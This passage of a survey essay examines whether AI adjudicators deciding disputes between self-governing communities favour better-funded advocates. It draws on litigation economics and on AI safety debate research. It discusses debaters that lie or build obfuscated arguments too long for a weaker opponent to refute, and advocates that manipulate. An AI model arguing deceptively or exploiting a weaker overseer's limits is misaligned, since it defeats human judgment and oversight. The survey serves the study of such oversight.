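# Unequal Advocates Before an AI Adjudicator: Who Wins Disputes Between Communities, and Whether the Advantage Can Be Corrected

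## Communities, advocates and the AI that decides between them

When many self-governing communities live under a few shared rules, someone has to interpret those rules and decide disputes between the communities. An AI system, here called the adjudicator, could do this. Each community would send an advocate, perhaps a person but more likely another AI system, to argue the community's side. Some communities can afford better advocates than others, so they may win more often than their cases deserve. Lawyers and economists have long studied this problem in human courts. Computer scientists have more recently begun to study it with AI systems as the advocates, the judges or both.

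### The framework and what it leaves open

The best-known account of such a society comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. To illustrate, he lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses and a few dozen others, and asks the reader to describe a society that would suit them all. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people found or join whatever communities they like and nobody may impose a vision of the good life on anyone else. The framework is libertarian, but the communities need not be. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) illustrates, one might have private property, another might be a commune or kibbutz, and another might organize its public life around a form of worship.

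Nozick starts from an imaginary model in which communities affect one another only by drawing away members. He then concedes that real communities interfere with one another and need some way to settle disputes, so he adds a central authority. It stops communities from invading each other, enforces each person's right to leave, and adjudicates "in some reasonable fashion" the conflicts that communities cannot settle peacefully. He says almost nothing about how it should adjudicate. He declines to say what form the authority should take, and he skips the question of how to control it because he has nothing to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. He also does not assume that any set of principles is clear and complete enough to cover every case, so the authority cannot rely on principles alone.

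The blogger Scott Alexander tells a similar story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), with more detail about how the system works. A wizard gives any group of like-minded people a ship and an island, then sets up a common government, UniGov, which has more duties than Nozick's. UniGov bans war, stops pollution that harms other islands, and keeps each community from broadcasting media that another does not want. It also guarantees that people can leave freely and sends a teacher to tell every child what other communities exist.

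Alexander wants such a thin government because a state that does more invites endless arguments, which the more powerful groups presumably win. A liberal state can confine itself to violence and theft, he writes, or it can also act against indirect harms, such as damage to the moral fabric of society. Once it acts against indirect harms, every ban depends on an argument about what causes what. His solution is the archipelago, where each group can go off and live as it likes. That works well enough within a community, but the arguments return in disputes between communities, because "pollution", "unwanted media" and "coercion" are loose terms too, and somebody will have to argue before UniGov about what they cover.

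In *E pluribus plurum*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2012) makes a related objection to Nozick, that an authority protecting the right to leave must decide how easy leaving should be, and so will never be merely a framework. Mark Friedman, in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, replies that Nozick was doing ideal theory, and that how a real state would behave is a separate question. This may rescue Nozick's theory, but it doesn't help anyone who has to run the framework, because interpreting the exit rule is part of the practical question Friedman sets aside.

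Members also have less protection from a bad adjudicator than from a bad community. Someone who dislikes one community's rules can move to another, but the new one has the same adjudicator. Even against a bad community, the freedom to move may protect people less than it seems to. Alexander himself points out that Americans can move freely among fifty states with quite different policies, but few move for political reasons.

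### A charge for leaving

Suppose the shared rules forbid communities to obstruct a member's departure. Community A educates its members at common expense and requires those who leave to pay for their schooling. Community B objects that this charge obstructs departure. B has the better case by 3 to 2, meaning that with equally good advocates B would win three such disputes in five. But A spends four times as much as B on advocacy.

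The figure of 3 to 2 is a benchmark stipulated for the example, and nobody inside the dispute could measure it. If B wins less than three times in five against A's larger budget, advocacy accounts for the shortfall.

Nozick and Alexander both anticipated this dispute. Nozick mentions a member whose community paid for his education after he explicitly agreed to use his skills there, but concludes only that the principles will be complicated. Alexander worries about families who move to a high-tax community for its schools and leave once their children have grown up. His UniGov taxes such people after they leave, but it also destroys any community that uses "the slightest amount of coercion" to keep a member. He does not explain why a bill for tens of thousands could never count as coercion.

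Governments have faced this question in practice. In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education, and the charge fell mainly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel. According to Time's *Ransom for Soviet Jews?*, it ranged from 4,800 rubles for a teachers' college to 21,000 for a doctorate, when the average graduate earned 120 to 150 rubles a month. The top fee was about twelve to fifteen years of an average graduate's wages.

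International law also has a rule on leaving, and it needs just as much interpretation. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) lists passport fees far above the cost of issuing a passport among the obstacles that concern the Committee. It permits restrictions that protect interests such as public order or the rights of others, if they are proportionate and no less intrusive measure would work. Both communities could cite this text. B would compare A's charge to the inflated passport fee. A would answer that it asks only for what the schooling cost, and that the members who stay and pay for the schools have rights too.

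The ruling on what "obstruct" means will determine whether A can recover the cost of its schools, and it will settle the same question for every other community with a similar charge. Nozick thought that a minimal state would be a poor target for people who want to use government for their own ends, because it has so few favours to hand out, but a favourable ruling here would be valuable to A. If skilful argument can sway the adjudicator, A could secure that ruling by openly paying for skilled advocates, without bribing anyone.

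### Skill, evidence and framing

A party's advocacy capacity is what it can bring to a dispute apart from the strength of its case. This capacity has three parts, and A could be ahead of B in any of them.

First, an advocate's skill can affect which arguments reach the AI, even when the facts and the rule stay the same. A's advocate might argue that a debt doesn't stop a member from leaving, because the member can go this afternoon and pay over twenty years. A decent reply is that a lifelong debt may keep people at home as surely as a locked gate, especially when A alone sets the amount. A weak advocate for B may never think of this, and may complain instead that A is greedy.

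Evidence is easier for A to gather than for B. A keeps the accounts and can document the cost of every year of school. B needs to find people who wanted to leave but stayed because of the charge, and those people live in A. The Soviet case shows how much a single fact can matter. *Soviet Union Defends Education Tax*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA, carried a statement in which the Soviet mission to the United Nations mentioned that citizens leaving for socialist countries paid nothing. That exemption is hard to explain if the tax was meant to recover the cost of education. Time adds that, by the Soviets' own admission, graduates repaid the cost through their work within four or five years. It would help B to know whether A waives its charge for members who move to friendly communities, and an advocate with the means to investigate might find out.

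Framing is the choice of terms used to put a question to the adjudicator. The Soviet mission described the fee as reimbursement, which, in JTA's report of its statement, "is not unusual". Senator Abraham Ribicoff, in Time's account, called the same fee ransom, and the civil rights campaigner Valery Chalidze called it debt bondage. Before the adjudicator, A will ask who should pay for the schooling of people who leave, and B will ask what a community may do to keep people in. The side whose question the adjudicator starts from is more likely to get the answer it wants.

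Argument, evidence and framing overlap in practice, since choosing which facts to stress is already a kind of framing. They are still worth distinguishing because better arguments and more evidence can help an adjudicator reach the right ruling, even when they come mostly from one side, whereas a frame adds no information. They also need different remedies. Giving B a more skilled advocate, for example, would not make A disclose its accounts.

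### Why the gaps could last

If every community can rent the same excellent advocate for next to nothing, A's fourfold spending gives it very little advantage. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the price of running AI models keeps falling and that a "good-enough" tier may serve for most purposes. The paper analyzes AI agents in general (systems that pursue goals on a user's behalf) and measures nothing about disputes, but it gives several reasons to expect that some gaps will remain.

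Wealth can give one community a better advocate than another. Providers charge more for stronger reasoning and faster responses. The cheaper product is good enough for most tasks, such as filling in a form, but the outcome of a dispute also depends on the other side's advocate, so a cheaper one may lose to a better one. A rich community can also pay to run many copies of its advocate at once, searching for precedents and trying out arguments, and submit only the best. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which extra agents helped most on the hardest tasks, but they also cite work in which very similar agents produced overlapping outputs, so the returns from adding more diminished sharply. A community with four times the budget may therefore gain much less than four times the advantage.

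Large communities have advantages besides money. Sharp and colleagues argue that dominant firms could use their private data to build better agents, which would attract more users and so produce more data. A large community that appears before the adjudicator every week would similarly learn which arguments succeed. It would also have reason to care about the precedent as well as the current case, an advantage that the legal scholar Marc Galanter attributed to frequent litigants in human courts.

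Cheaper computing would not close the remaining two gaps. The first is that agents differ in disposition as well as ability, and an aggressive one can do well in a negotiation. A community that refuses to use a manipulative advocate may do worse than one that will, however much it spends. The second is that some values are hard to express in the adjudicator's terms. Alexander observes that the neutral principle of a liberal order has to be something like harm, not the Bible or *Atlas Shrugged*. A community that cares about income can show a loss in figures, but one that cares about a sacred obligation between the generations has to restate its complaint as harm before anyone will weigh it, and much of what it cares about may be lost in the process.

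### Open to argument, but not ruled by the better arguer

An adjudicator that ignored advocates altogether would be a bad remedy, though it is the obvious one. Suttle and Lillis (2026) explain why in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, which tests AI judges on contested appeal cases. The principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides rests on fairness to the parties and on the older idea that someone who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. The hearing is a sham unless it might change the judge's mind. But the decision must remain the judge's own, and a judge who always sides with the most convincing advocate, or with whoever spoke last, has handed it to the parties.

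Persuadability is how much a judge's decision changes when the advocates change but the case stays the same. Some persuadability may be desirable, because the ruling should shift if A's advocate makes a sound point that the adjudicator would otherwise have missed. But an adjudicator that weighed every argument correctly, yet considered only the arguments it heard, would still lean towards A, because it would never hear some of B's good arguments. To avoid this, it would have to think of those arguments itself.

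How much unequal advocacy matters depends on the question. If A locked its gates, any competent judge could see without an advocate's help that it was obstructing departure. This is an easy question, meaning that competent judges find the answer whoever argues, and anyone testing a judge can count the mistakes. The education charge is a hard question, one on which competent experts disagree. A tester can see whether the rulings change when the advocates change, but has no agreed answer to check them against.

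To find hard questions for a test, Suttle and Lillis use appeal cases in which at least one judge dissented. They reason that appellate judges are competent and are trying to get the answer right, so disagreement among them suggests a hard question. This marker is sensible but rough. A dissent may reflect one judge's politics more than any difficulty in the law, and a unanimous court may have found the case very hard.

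### Kinds of evidence

Economic models of litigation calculate each side's chance of winning from the merits and the spending. They can show how B's three-in-five chance shrinks as effort counts for more, but not how much effort counts with an actual judge. In AI debate research, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question. Researchers often know the correct answer and can count errors, but a dispute over an education charge has no agreed correct answer. Experiments with unequal AI advocates on contested legal cases are closer to the dispute between A and B. In these experiments, researchers can use a side swap, running the same case again with the advocates exchanged. If the same advocate wins both times, the merits did not decide the case. Experiments on persuasion and bargaining show how far a stronger AI system can move a person or a weaker system when there is no judge.

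Human courts provide evidence from disputes with real stakes. When lawyers are assigned at random, a systematic difference in results between groups of lawyers is probably due to the lawyers. Ordinary court records cover far more disputes, including some between states, but they are harder to interpret because parties choose which cases to settle, and that choice distorts the win rates. The evidence on corrections covers two kinds of change. One would make the advocates more equal, in the spirit of the legal principle called equality of arms, and the other would change how the adjudicator decides.

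## Economic models of unequal parties before a judge

A knows things about its schools that neither B nor the adjudicator knows, and A chooses which of them to show. Economists have modelled disputes like this since the 1980s, with a judge in place of the adjudicator. They use disclosure models to study how much a judge can learn when the parties already hold evidence and each shows only what helps it. They use contest models to study how far a bigger budget improves a party's odds when the parties buy evidence and argument. Inequality between the parties does little harm if the judge knows how well equipped each side is, which economists often assume in disclosure models but usually don't in contest models.

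### What a judge can learn from silence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; final version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Much of the later work starts from this paper. In their model, parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. They found that competition may not be necessary, because a sufficiently sceptical judge can get the truth out of a single interested party.

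To see why, suppose the dispute over the education charge depends on what A spends on schooling a member. The figure is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand, each equally likely, and A wants the judge to think it is high. A can open its accounts or keep them shut. If A always kept them shut, the judge would guess the average, which is 30. But then A would do better to open them whenever the figure was 40 or 50, so shut accounts would mean 10, 20 or 30, with an average of 20. A would then gain by showing a 30 as well. That would leave 10 or 20, with an average of 15, so A would also gain by showing a 20. Only a figure of 10 is never worth showing, so the judge can take shut accounts to mean 10. Economists call this unravelling. The judge can skip the steps and assume the worst about whatever A withholds.

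That judge has to know that A has the accounts, which way A wants the ruling to go, and what the figures could be. A naive judge, who takes the record at face value, knows none of this. Competition can still inform such a judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose B has a copy of the accounts too. A will produce the accounts if the judge is about to rely on a figure that is too low, and B will if the figure is too high. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition in general terms, saying that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

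The condition can fail even between rivals. A and B disagree about this charge, but both may prefer to hide, for example, how hard they make it for parents to leave with their children. Neither would then correct a naive judge. Milgrom and Roberts found that when neither scepticism nor opposed interests is enough, only competition and a sophisticated judge together suffice.

Everything so far also depends on the parties having the evidence. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, say that the problem is straightforward when both litigants are known to have access to all the evidence and submitting it costs little compared with the stakes. But B has no copy of A's accounts, so a naive judge is less protected from mistakes, because the party who would gain by correcting one may be unable to. Assuming the worst about B doesn't help a sceptical judge either, since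 B may be silent only because it could not afford to look. Unravelling can also stop on A's side. If A might honestly have lost its accounts, it can hide embarrassing ones by claiming to have none.

Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* drops the assumption that evidence must be genuine. In its model, the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party behaved, so a judge can learn from a party's ability to produce evidence even if it could be faked. This works less well between unequal parties. If one party can produce any evidence cheaply because it is rich, the judge learns little about its conduct from the evidence it produces.

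### Placing the burden on the party that should know

A judge who cannot assume the worst about a silent party can still consider which party would have been more likely to speak. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models this with an arbitrator who must set compensation from what the two parties submit and cannot check what either of them knows. The unravelling argument fails in this setting, but Shin finds a fairly simple decision rule that depends on how well informed each party is.

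Suppose a single fact decides the dispute and is equally likely to favour A or B. A can prove a favourable fact 90% of the time and B only 30% of the time. In 100 such disputes, the fact favours A in 50, and A fails to prove it in 5 of them. It favours B in the other 50, and B fails to prove it in 35. Both parties are therefore silent in 40 disputes, and the fact favours B in 35 of those, or 87.5%. Silence from both parties is therefore good evidence for B.

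| When both sides are silent, the judge | Correct rulings | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules for B | 95% | 45% | 55% |
| tosses a coin | 80% | 65% | 35% |
| rules for A | 65% | 85% | 15% |

Each side deserves to win half the time, but a seemingly neutral coin toss gives A nearly two wins in three. The last row shows the ordinary legal rule that whoever complains must prove the complaint. Under this rule B, the complainant, wins 15% of disputes.

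If the judge rules for B when neither side presents evidence, A bears the burden of proof and B's ability to find evidence no longer matters. The judge would still be right 95% of the time if B had no investigators. All the remaining errors hurt A, which sometimes loses a dispute it should have won because it could not prove a true fact. B also has no reason to look for evidence. That does no harm in this example, but it might in a dispute with several relevant facts, some of which only B could discover.

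Demougin and Fluet give a numerical example of a lawsuit over careless conduct, in which both sides always have some basic evidence and each may or may not have the rest. Taken at face value, one piece of basic evidence favours the plaintiff by odds of 1.7 to 1. The odds stay there if the two sides are equally likely to have the rest, because their motives for hiding evidence cancel out. If the plaintiff has an 80% chance of access and the defendant 60%, the odds fall to 0.95 to 1, and the plaintiff loses on evidence that would otherwise have won. If the plaintiff has the 60% chance and the defendant the 80%, the odds rise to 3.1 to 1, more than three times as high for the same piece of evidence. The court in this example aims to deter carelessness, which isn't quite the same as being right as often as possible, but the burden of proof tends to fall on the better-informed side for much the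 same reason.

Expectations can also keep a weak party out of court. Suppose everyone expects the court to hold silence against the defendant. A victim with only basic evidence will sue, and a careful defendant will supply the rest if it can. If everyone instead expects the court to demand more from the victim, the victim won't sue. Even if the victim did, the defendant wouldn't bother with costly evidence, so the court could learn nothing from its silence. Demougin and Fluet show that either pattern can sustain itself under the same rules of proof. In the second, B never brings its complaint, so counting wins and losses wouldn't reveal the problem. To reach the better pattern, they suggest either fixing the burden of proof in advance for a class of cases or letting the judge announce during the hearing how it will rule if no more evidence comes in.

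Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, also compares a judge who hears the parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the lone investigator is on average as well informed as they are, because only a judge with parties can allocate the burden of proof. In the example above, such an investigator would find the fact 60% of the time, the average of 90% and 30%. If the investigator otherwise tosses a coin, since a failed search gives no evidence about whom the fact favours, the ruling is right 80% of the time. The judge who hears A and B is right 95% of the time. The entire gain in this example comes from the gap between the parties, which lets a judge who knows about it learn from their silence. If each party could prove its case 60% of the time, silence would be uninformative and the judge would also be right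 80% of the time.

But the judge does need to know which party is better informed. A judge who gets this backwards, and rules for A when both are silent, is right only 65% of the time. When the starting odds are even, knowing which side is better informed is enough. Otherwise the judge also needs to know the size of the gap. If the fact favours A four times in five to begin with, ruling for B when both are silent is correct if A can prove its case 90% of the time, but a mistake if A can prove it 70% of the time. These models do not cover how a judge would find out such numbers, and A has a strong incentive to look less capable than it is.

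Lawyers bring expertise as well as access. *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) models lawyers who are better than their clients at assessing evidence. Their advice has no effect on the outcome if they disclose everything favourable. It can help the client if the lawyer can credibly advise holding back some favourable evidence, or if advice is costly. Costly advice is the worrying case for B, because A can pay for it more easily.

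### The best of many attempts

True evidence can still mislead if a party has picked it from a large set. Suppose A surveys former members about whether the charge made it hard to leave. Each survey gives a score between 0 and 1, and a high score makes the charge look harmless. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the scores are pure luck, spread evenly over that range. A single survey then averages 0.5, but A runs nine and submits only the one with the highest score. The chance that all nine fall below some score x is x⁹, so the highest averages 0.9. In general, the highest of n scores averages n/(n + 1).

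A judge who knows that A ran nine surveys can correct for this. Luck alone would produce a best score of 0.9 in nine attempts, so A's 0.9 should count for no more than a 0.5 from someone who ran one survey. If the judge thinks A ran only four, they will expect 0.8 and give A credit for the extra 0.1. A judge who doesn't know how many surveys A ran cannot calculate a discount.

Sometimes one side's selection cancels the other's. If B also runs nine surveys and submits the lowest, its score averages 0.1, and a naive judge who takes the midpoint arrives at 0.5, the right answer. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) found something similar in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, which models jurors who have a prior bias and treat selected evidence as if it were a random sample. These jurors still reach the decision they would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.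 Froeb and Kobayashi concluded that critics may overstate the damage done by biased juries.

The proviso is serious for B, because evidence costs money and a party that expects to lose may not pay for any. A party that pays for some can still have too little. If B can afford only one survey in the example above, its score averages 0.5, and the midpoint moves to 0.7 in A's favour. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), by the same economists, compares a judge who relies on each side's most favourable evidence with one who averages a neutral sample. Neither system is always better, because the parties have better information but the neutral sample has no slant.

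How the judge divides its attention also affects whether opposite selections cancel. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) models two advocates who each hold a large pile of genuine findings. One finding in five has the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the judge's estimate to be high, the other wants it low, and the judge naively averages whatever it sees. If each advocate fills half the record, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and the judge arrives at 6.5 because the rare 9s get as much weight as the common 4s.

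Cao and Sun's alternative is to give each finding a fixed weight in advance, which lapses if the advocate holding the finding withholds it. When the advocates' total weights are equal, they have equal opportunities to speak. The first can then use only a fifth of its share while the second uses four fifths, and the judge's average comes out at 5. The remedy depends on that equality, though. If the first advocate controls four fifths of the total weight, the same formula returns the judge's average to 6.5.

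Real judges are probably less naive than this one. Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people trust selected evidence too much, but these experiments do not show that people ignore selection completely. Full rationality does not always help either. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) study when evidence stays useful without strong assumptions about how well the litigant and the judge reason. Evidence may mislead when the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value. A could well be such a litigant, because it knows far more about its schools than any single document reveals.

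### Why use partisans at all?

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the standard economic reason for a judge to use partisans rather than a neutral investigator. Partisans select their evidence, but they look harder for it. In the model, there may be evidence for A and evidence for B, finding either takes work, and investigators' pay can depend only on the final decision. If evidence for only one side is found, that side wins. If evidence for both or neither is found, the judge leaves things as they are.

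In this setting, it is difficult to motivate a single investigator to search for evidence on both sides. An investigator who is paid when the judge changes something will stop after finding evidence for A, because evidence for B would cancel it. If the pay comes when the judge changes nothing, the investigator can earn it without searching. Two advocates, each paid for winning, will both search. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the argument to contracts that pay for the information itself, and again finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts.

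This argument supports having an advocate on each side, but it doesn't justify letting one be much stronger. In these models the decision maker designs the system and sets the rewards, whereas A and B hire their own advocates and spend what they can afford. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that an adversarial system always delivers a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But private wealth then limits how much each party can investigate, which could create large inequalities, so a system of state-controlled investigation may still be better. The argument from motivation may also be weaker for an AI adjudicator, which might search both sides of a question without being rewarded for either.

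### How far spending moves the odds

So far money has mattered only through the evidence it turns up. Contest models cover evidence and argument together, with a single formula for the chance of winning. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, trace the best-known branch of this work to the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 modelled people spending money to win favours from a government. In Tullock's contest the odds of winning are the ratio of the two sides' efforts, raised to a power r. This exponent is the decisiveness of effort. Tullock's formula has no place for merits, which makes sense for a scramble for favours but not for a lawsuit. Models of litigation add them:

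odds that A wins = (merit ratio) × (effort ratio)^r

B has the better case by 3 to 2, so A's merit ratio is 2/3. A spends four times as much as B, so its effort ratio is 4. If their advocates were equal, A would win 40% of the time.

| Decisiveness of effort (r) | A's spending multiplies its odds by | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.29 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 43% |
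| 1 | 4 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 16 | 91% | 9% |

A becomes the favourite once r exceeds about 0.29, because four raised to the power r is then greater than 1.5 and outweighs B's better case. The party with the weaker case can therefore be the favourite even when effort doesn't count for very much.

Skaperdas and Vaidya derive such a formula from a judge who starts with prior odds, compares the strength of the two sides' evidence, and updates by Bayes's rule. They assume that the judge responds to the ratio of the two strengths, raised to a power, because experiments on perception have found that people respond to brightness and loudness in roughly that way. A side's evidence is stronger when it spends more and when the truth is on its side. The resulting odds are a product of the judge's leanings, the truth and the spending. The judge sees neither how much each side spent nor how spending turns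 into evidence, so the bigger spender can mislead the judge. A judge who knew both could correct for A's advantage by dividing it out of the odds.

The model's last step is rather awkward. It turns the judge's beliefs into the odds in the table by assuming that a judge who is 73% convinced by A rules for A 73% of the time, as if tossing a weighted coin. Most judges would rule for the side they find more convincing. Skaperdas and Vaidya show that the smooth formula still holds if the parties are unsure of the judge's leanings. If they know the leanings exactly, the side with the stronger evidence is certain to win. In the running example, B would then win every such dispute with r below 0.29 and lose every one with r above it. Communities that could test their arguments beforehand on a copy of the adjudicator might face something close to this all-or-nothing outcome.

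*Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (Katz, 1988) reaches a similar formula from a different model of judging. The judge adds the plaintiff's arguments to the merits, which are a head start for one side measured in arguments. The judge then compares this total with the defendant's arguments plus random noise, and finds for the side with the higher total. If arguments grow with the logarithm of spending and the noise follows a logistic distribution (a common bell-like curve), the odds are again merits times effort. When the merits are even, the plaintiff's chance of winning is its share of total spending.

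In his model, an extra argument is worth most in a close case, where a small push can change the result, so money does the most harm on hard questions. If B's case were better by 99 to 1, as it might be if A locked its gates, A's fourfold spending at r = 1 would raise A's chance of winning from 1% to only about 4%. In the dispute over the charge, the same spending raises it from 40% to 73%.

A noisier judge does not help B either. In Katz's rule, more noise reduces the influence of both merits and effort, so A's advantage in advocacy matters less, but so does B's better case, and each side's chance of winning moves towards one half.

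Katz also lets the parties choose what to spend. Once A is ahead, more spending by A makes the case less close and B's next argument less valuable, so B has reason to spend less. If B spends more, A responds by spending more too. Under the simple assumptions above, each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake, divided by what its advocacy costs. A fourfold gap could arise because A's advocates cost a quarter as much, or because the ruling is worth four times as much to A, for instance as a precedent for its other charges. Wealth alone makes no difference, since even a rich party stops when the next argument costs more than it is worth. Wealth matters when the poorer side cannot raise the money for an argument worth making, which is the inequality Demougin and Deffains have in mind.

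Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, ask when such a contest is just, meaning that the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's true degree of fault. This standard resembles the benchmark of three wins in five for B. It suits awards that a judge can split better than it suits yes-or-no rulings, where one might want the better case to win every time. They solve the model both for parties who choose their efforts simultaneously and for a party who commits first. They find that whether the result is just depends on how decisive effort is relative to true fault. The effect of r therefore depends on how strongly the judge responds to merit. If a judge responded to the square of the merit ratio, A would not become the favourite until r reached about 0.58.

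None of these economists can say what r is for an actual judge, and it may not be one number. It combines how well spending buys evidence with how strongly evidence affects the judge's decision. Suppose that spending buys surveys, as in the earlier example, that each side submits its best, and that the judge weighs the two scores by their ratio. If B runs one survey and A runs four, their best scores average 0.5 and 0.8. Using those averages, A's chance rises from 40% to about 52%. If B runs nine and A runs thirty-six, the averages are 0.9 and 0.97, and A's chance is only 42%. A outspends B four to one in both cases, but this matters much less when both sides can afford many surveys. Skaperdas and Vaidya also derive a formula that uses the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio, and we cannot choose between the two formulas by theory alone.

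A side swap can measure how much the stronger advocate improves its side's odds, even if the merits are unknown. A argues first with the stronger advocate and then with the weaker one. At r = 1, A's odds would be 8 to 3 the first time and 1 to 6 the second, or 73% and 14%. Dividing the first odds by the second cancels the merits and gives sixteen. The square root, four, is the factor by which the stronger advocate multiplies its side's odds, and it equals the effort ratio raised to the power r. To find r itself, an experimenter would also need to know the effort ratio, which is easy to calculate when the advocates differ in budget but far from obvious when one is simply a better AI model.

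## AI debate: proofs, and experiments where the right answer is known

A better AI advocate raises its side's odds, but we cannot calculate by how much from the contest formula. AI safety researchers have asked whether the right rules of argument could make the truth win regardless of which side has the better advocate. They developed their method, called debate, to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, so they mostly worry about a weak judge listening to two strong debaters. For A and B, the gap in strength between the two debaters matters at least as much. Theorists have studied that gap, but most experimenters have used equally strong debaters.

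### The game and the theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because whoever gains from a fact will mention it. Milgrom and Roberts made much the same argument about rival parties with evidence, and debate extends it to chains of reply and counter-reply.

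The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where it holds, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since any lie gives the opponent a chance to refute it.

"AI Safety via Debate" supports the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A judge with little time can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If a single adviser gives the judge a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play optimally over many turns, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians believe this class is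 far larger than the set of questions the judge can settle with one adviser.

For example, Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks a half whose count is false. Alice then divides that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob picks again. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, so the judge can reject a false total by checking whether that one number is prime.

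Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which saw only six in total. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the program arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of debates. That figure fell to 74.4% when its opponent didn't have to name a digit in advance and could switch digits during the debate.

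### What the theorem asks of the weaker side

Bob has to find the false half in every round of the prime-counting game. If he points to a half that Alice counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If he picks correctly 95% of the time, he exposes the lie in only about 36% of twenty-round debates, because 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36. If he picks correctly 99% of the time, he exposes it in about 82%. An honest Alice must likewise give correct counts in every round, because one slip can lose her a debate she deserved to win.

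The theorem excludes these slips by assuming optimal play. Formally, Alice wins if she can make a statement that survives every possible reply, including replies that no actual Bob would think of. In the dispute over the education charge, this means assuming that even a weak advocate for B will compare a lifelong debt to a locked gate.

Irving and colleagues write that debate relies on agents being "approximately matched in strength", because a debater who is too strong may be able to lie in ways that its opponent cannot refute. Their solution is to use two copies of the same network. An AI company that trains its own debaters can do this easily, but communities that hire their own advocates may end up with unequal ones.

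Their game also differs from a lawsuit because the agents choose their own answers and may even agree, so no agent has to defend a falsehood. A and B cannot choose their positions, so one of them must always argue the weaker case.

Under some conditions a weaker debater is safe. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debaters who can only reveal true facts, and a judge who draws the right conclusion from the facts revealed. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the opponent's skill makes no difference. B would be safe in such a debate if it knew all the relevant facts, but it may not, which was also a problem in the disclosure models. Outside such simple cases, Kovařík and Carey expect stronger debaters to win even when the situation favours the weaker one.

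### Long arguments and limited computing power

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a liar can beat even an equal opponent. Suppose A submits a hundred-step forecast concluding that the charge deters nobody. One step is wrong, but finding it would take more work than either side can do. B may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but the rules require it to identify the wrong step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the opponent can do no better than guess at random, which would give B one chance in a hundred of finding the error.

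B could say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. A judge who accepted this reply would therefore reject good arguments along with bad ones.

Barnes and Christiano's problem arises even between equals, but inequality makes it worse. B may be unable to find an error that an opponent as capable as A would find in an hour, so A has many more arguments that B cannot answer.

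Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since tried to reduce the work that the honest side must do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), they design debates in which the side with the correct answer has a winning strategy that takes a limited amount of computing time, whatever the opponent does. If that limit is 1,000 hours, and B is right and has 1,000 hours available, A gains nothing by using a million, so A's extra effort is no longer decisive in the sense used in contest models.

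This is the most encouraging theoretical result for a poorer community, but B must be able to put in the first 1,000 hours. If it has only 500, the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only questions that someone can settle by following a definite procedure, with a judge who can check individual steps. It does not help an honest debater who has good reason to think a long argument is wrong but cannot work through it.

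The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability and doesn't have to name the false one. In the hundred-step forecast, B could give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole forecast has only a 37% chance of being right, so B can express its doubt without finding the mistake. The prover can challenge any estimate it thinks is too high or too low.

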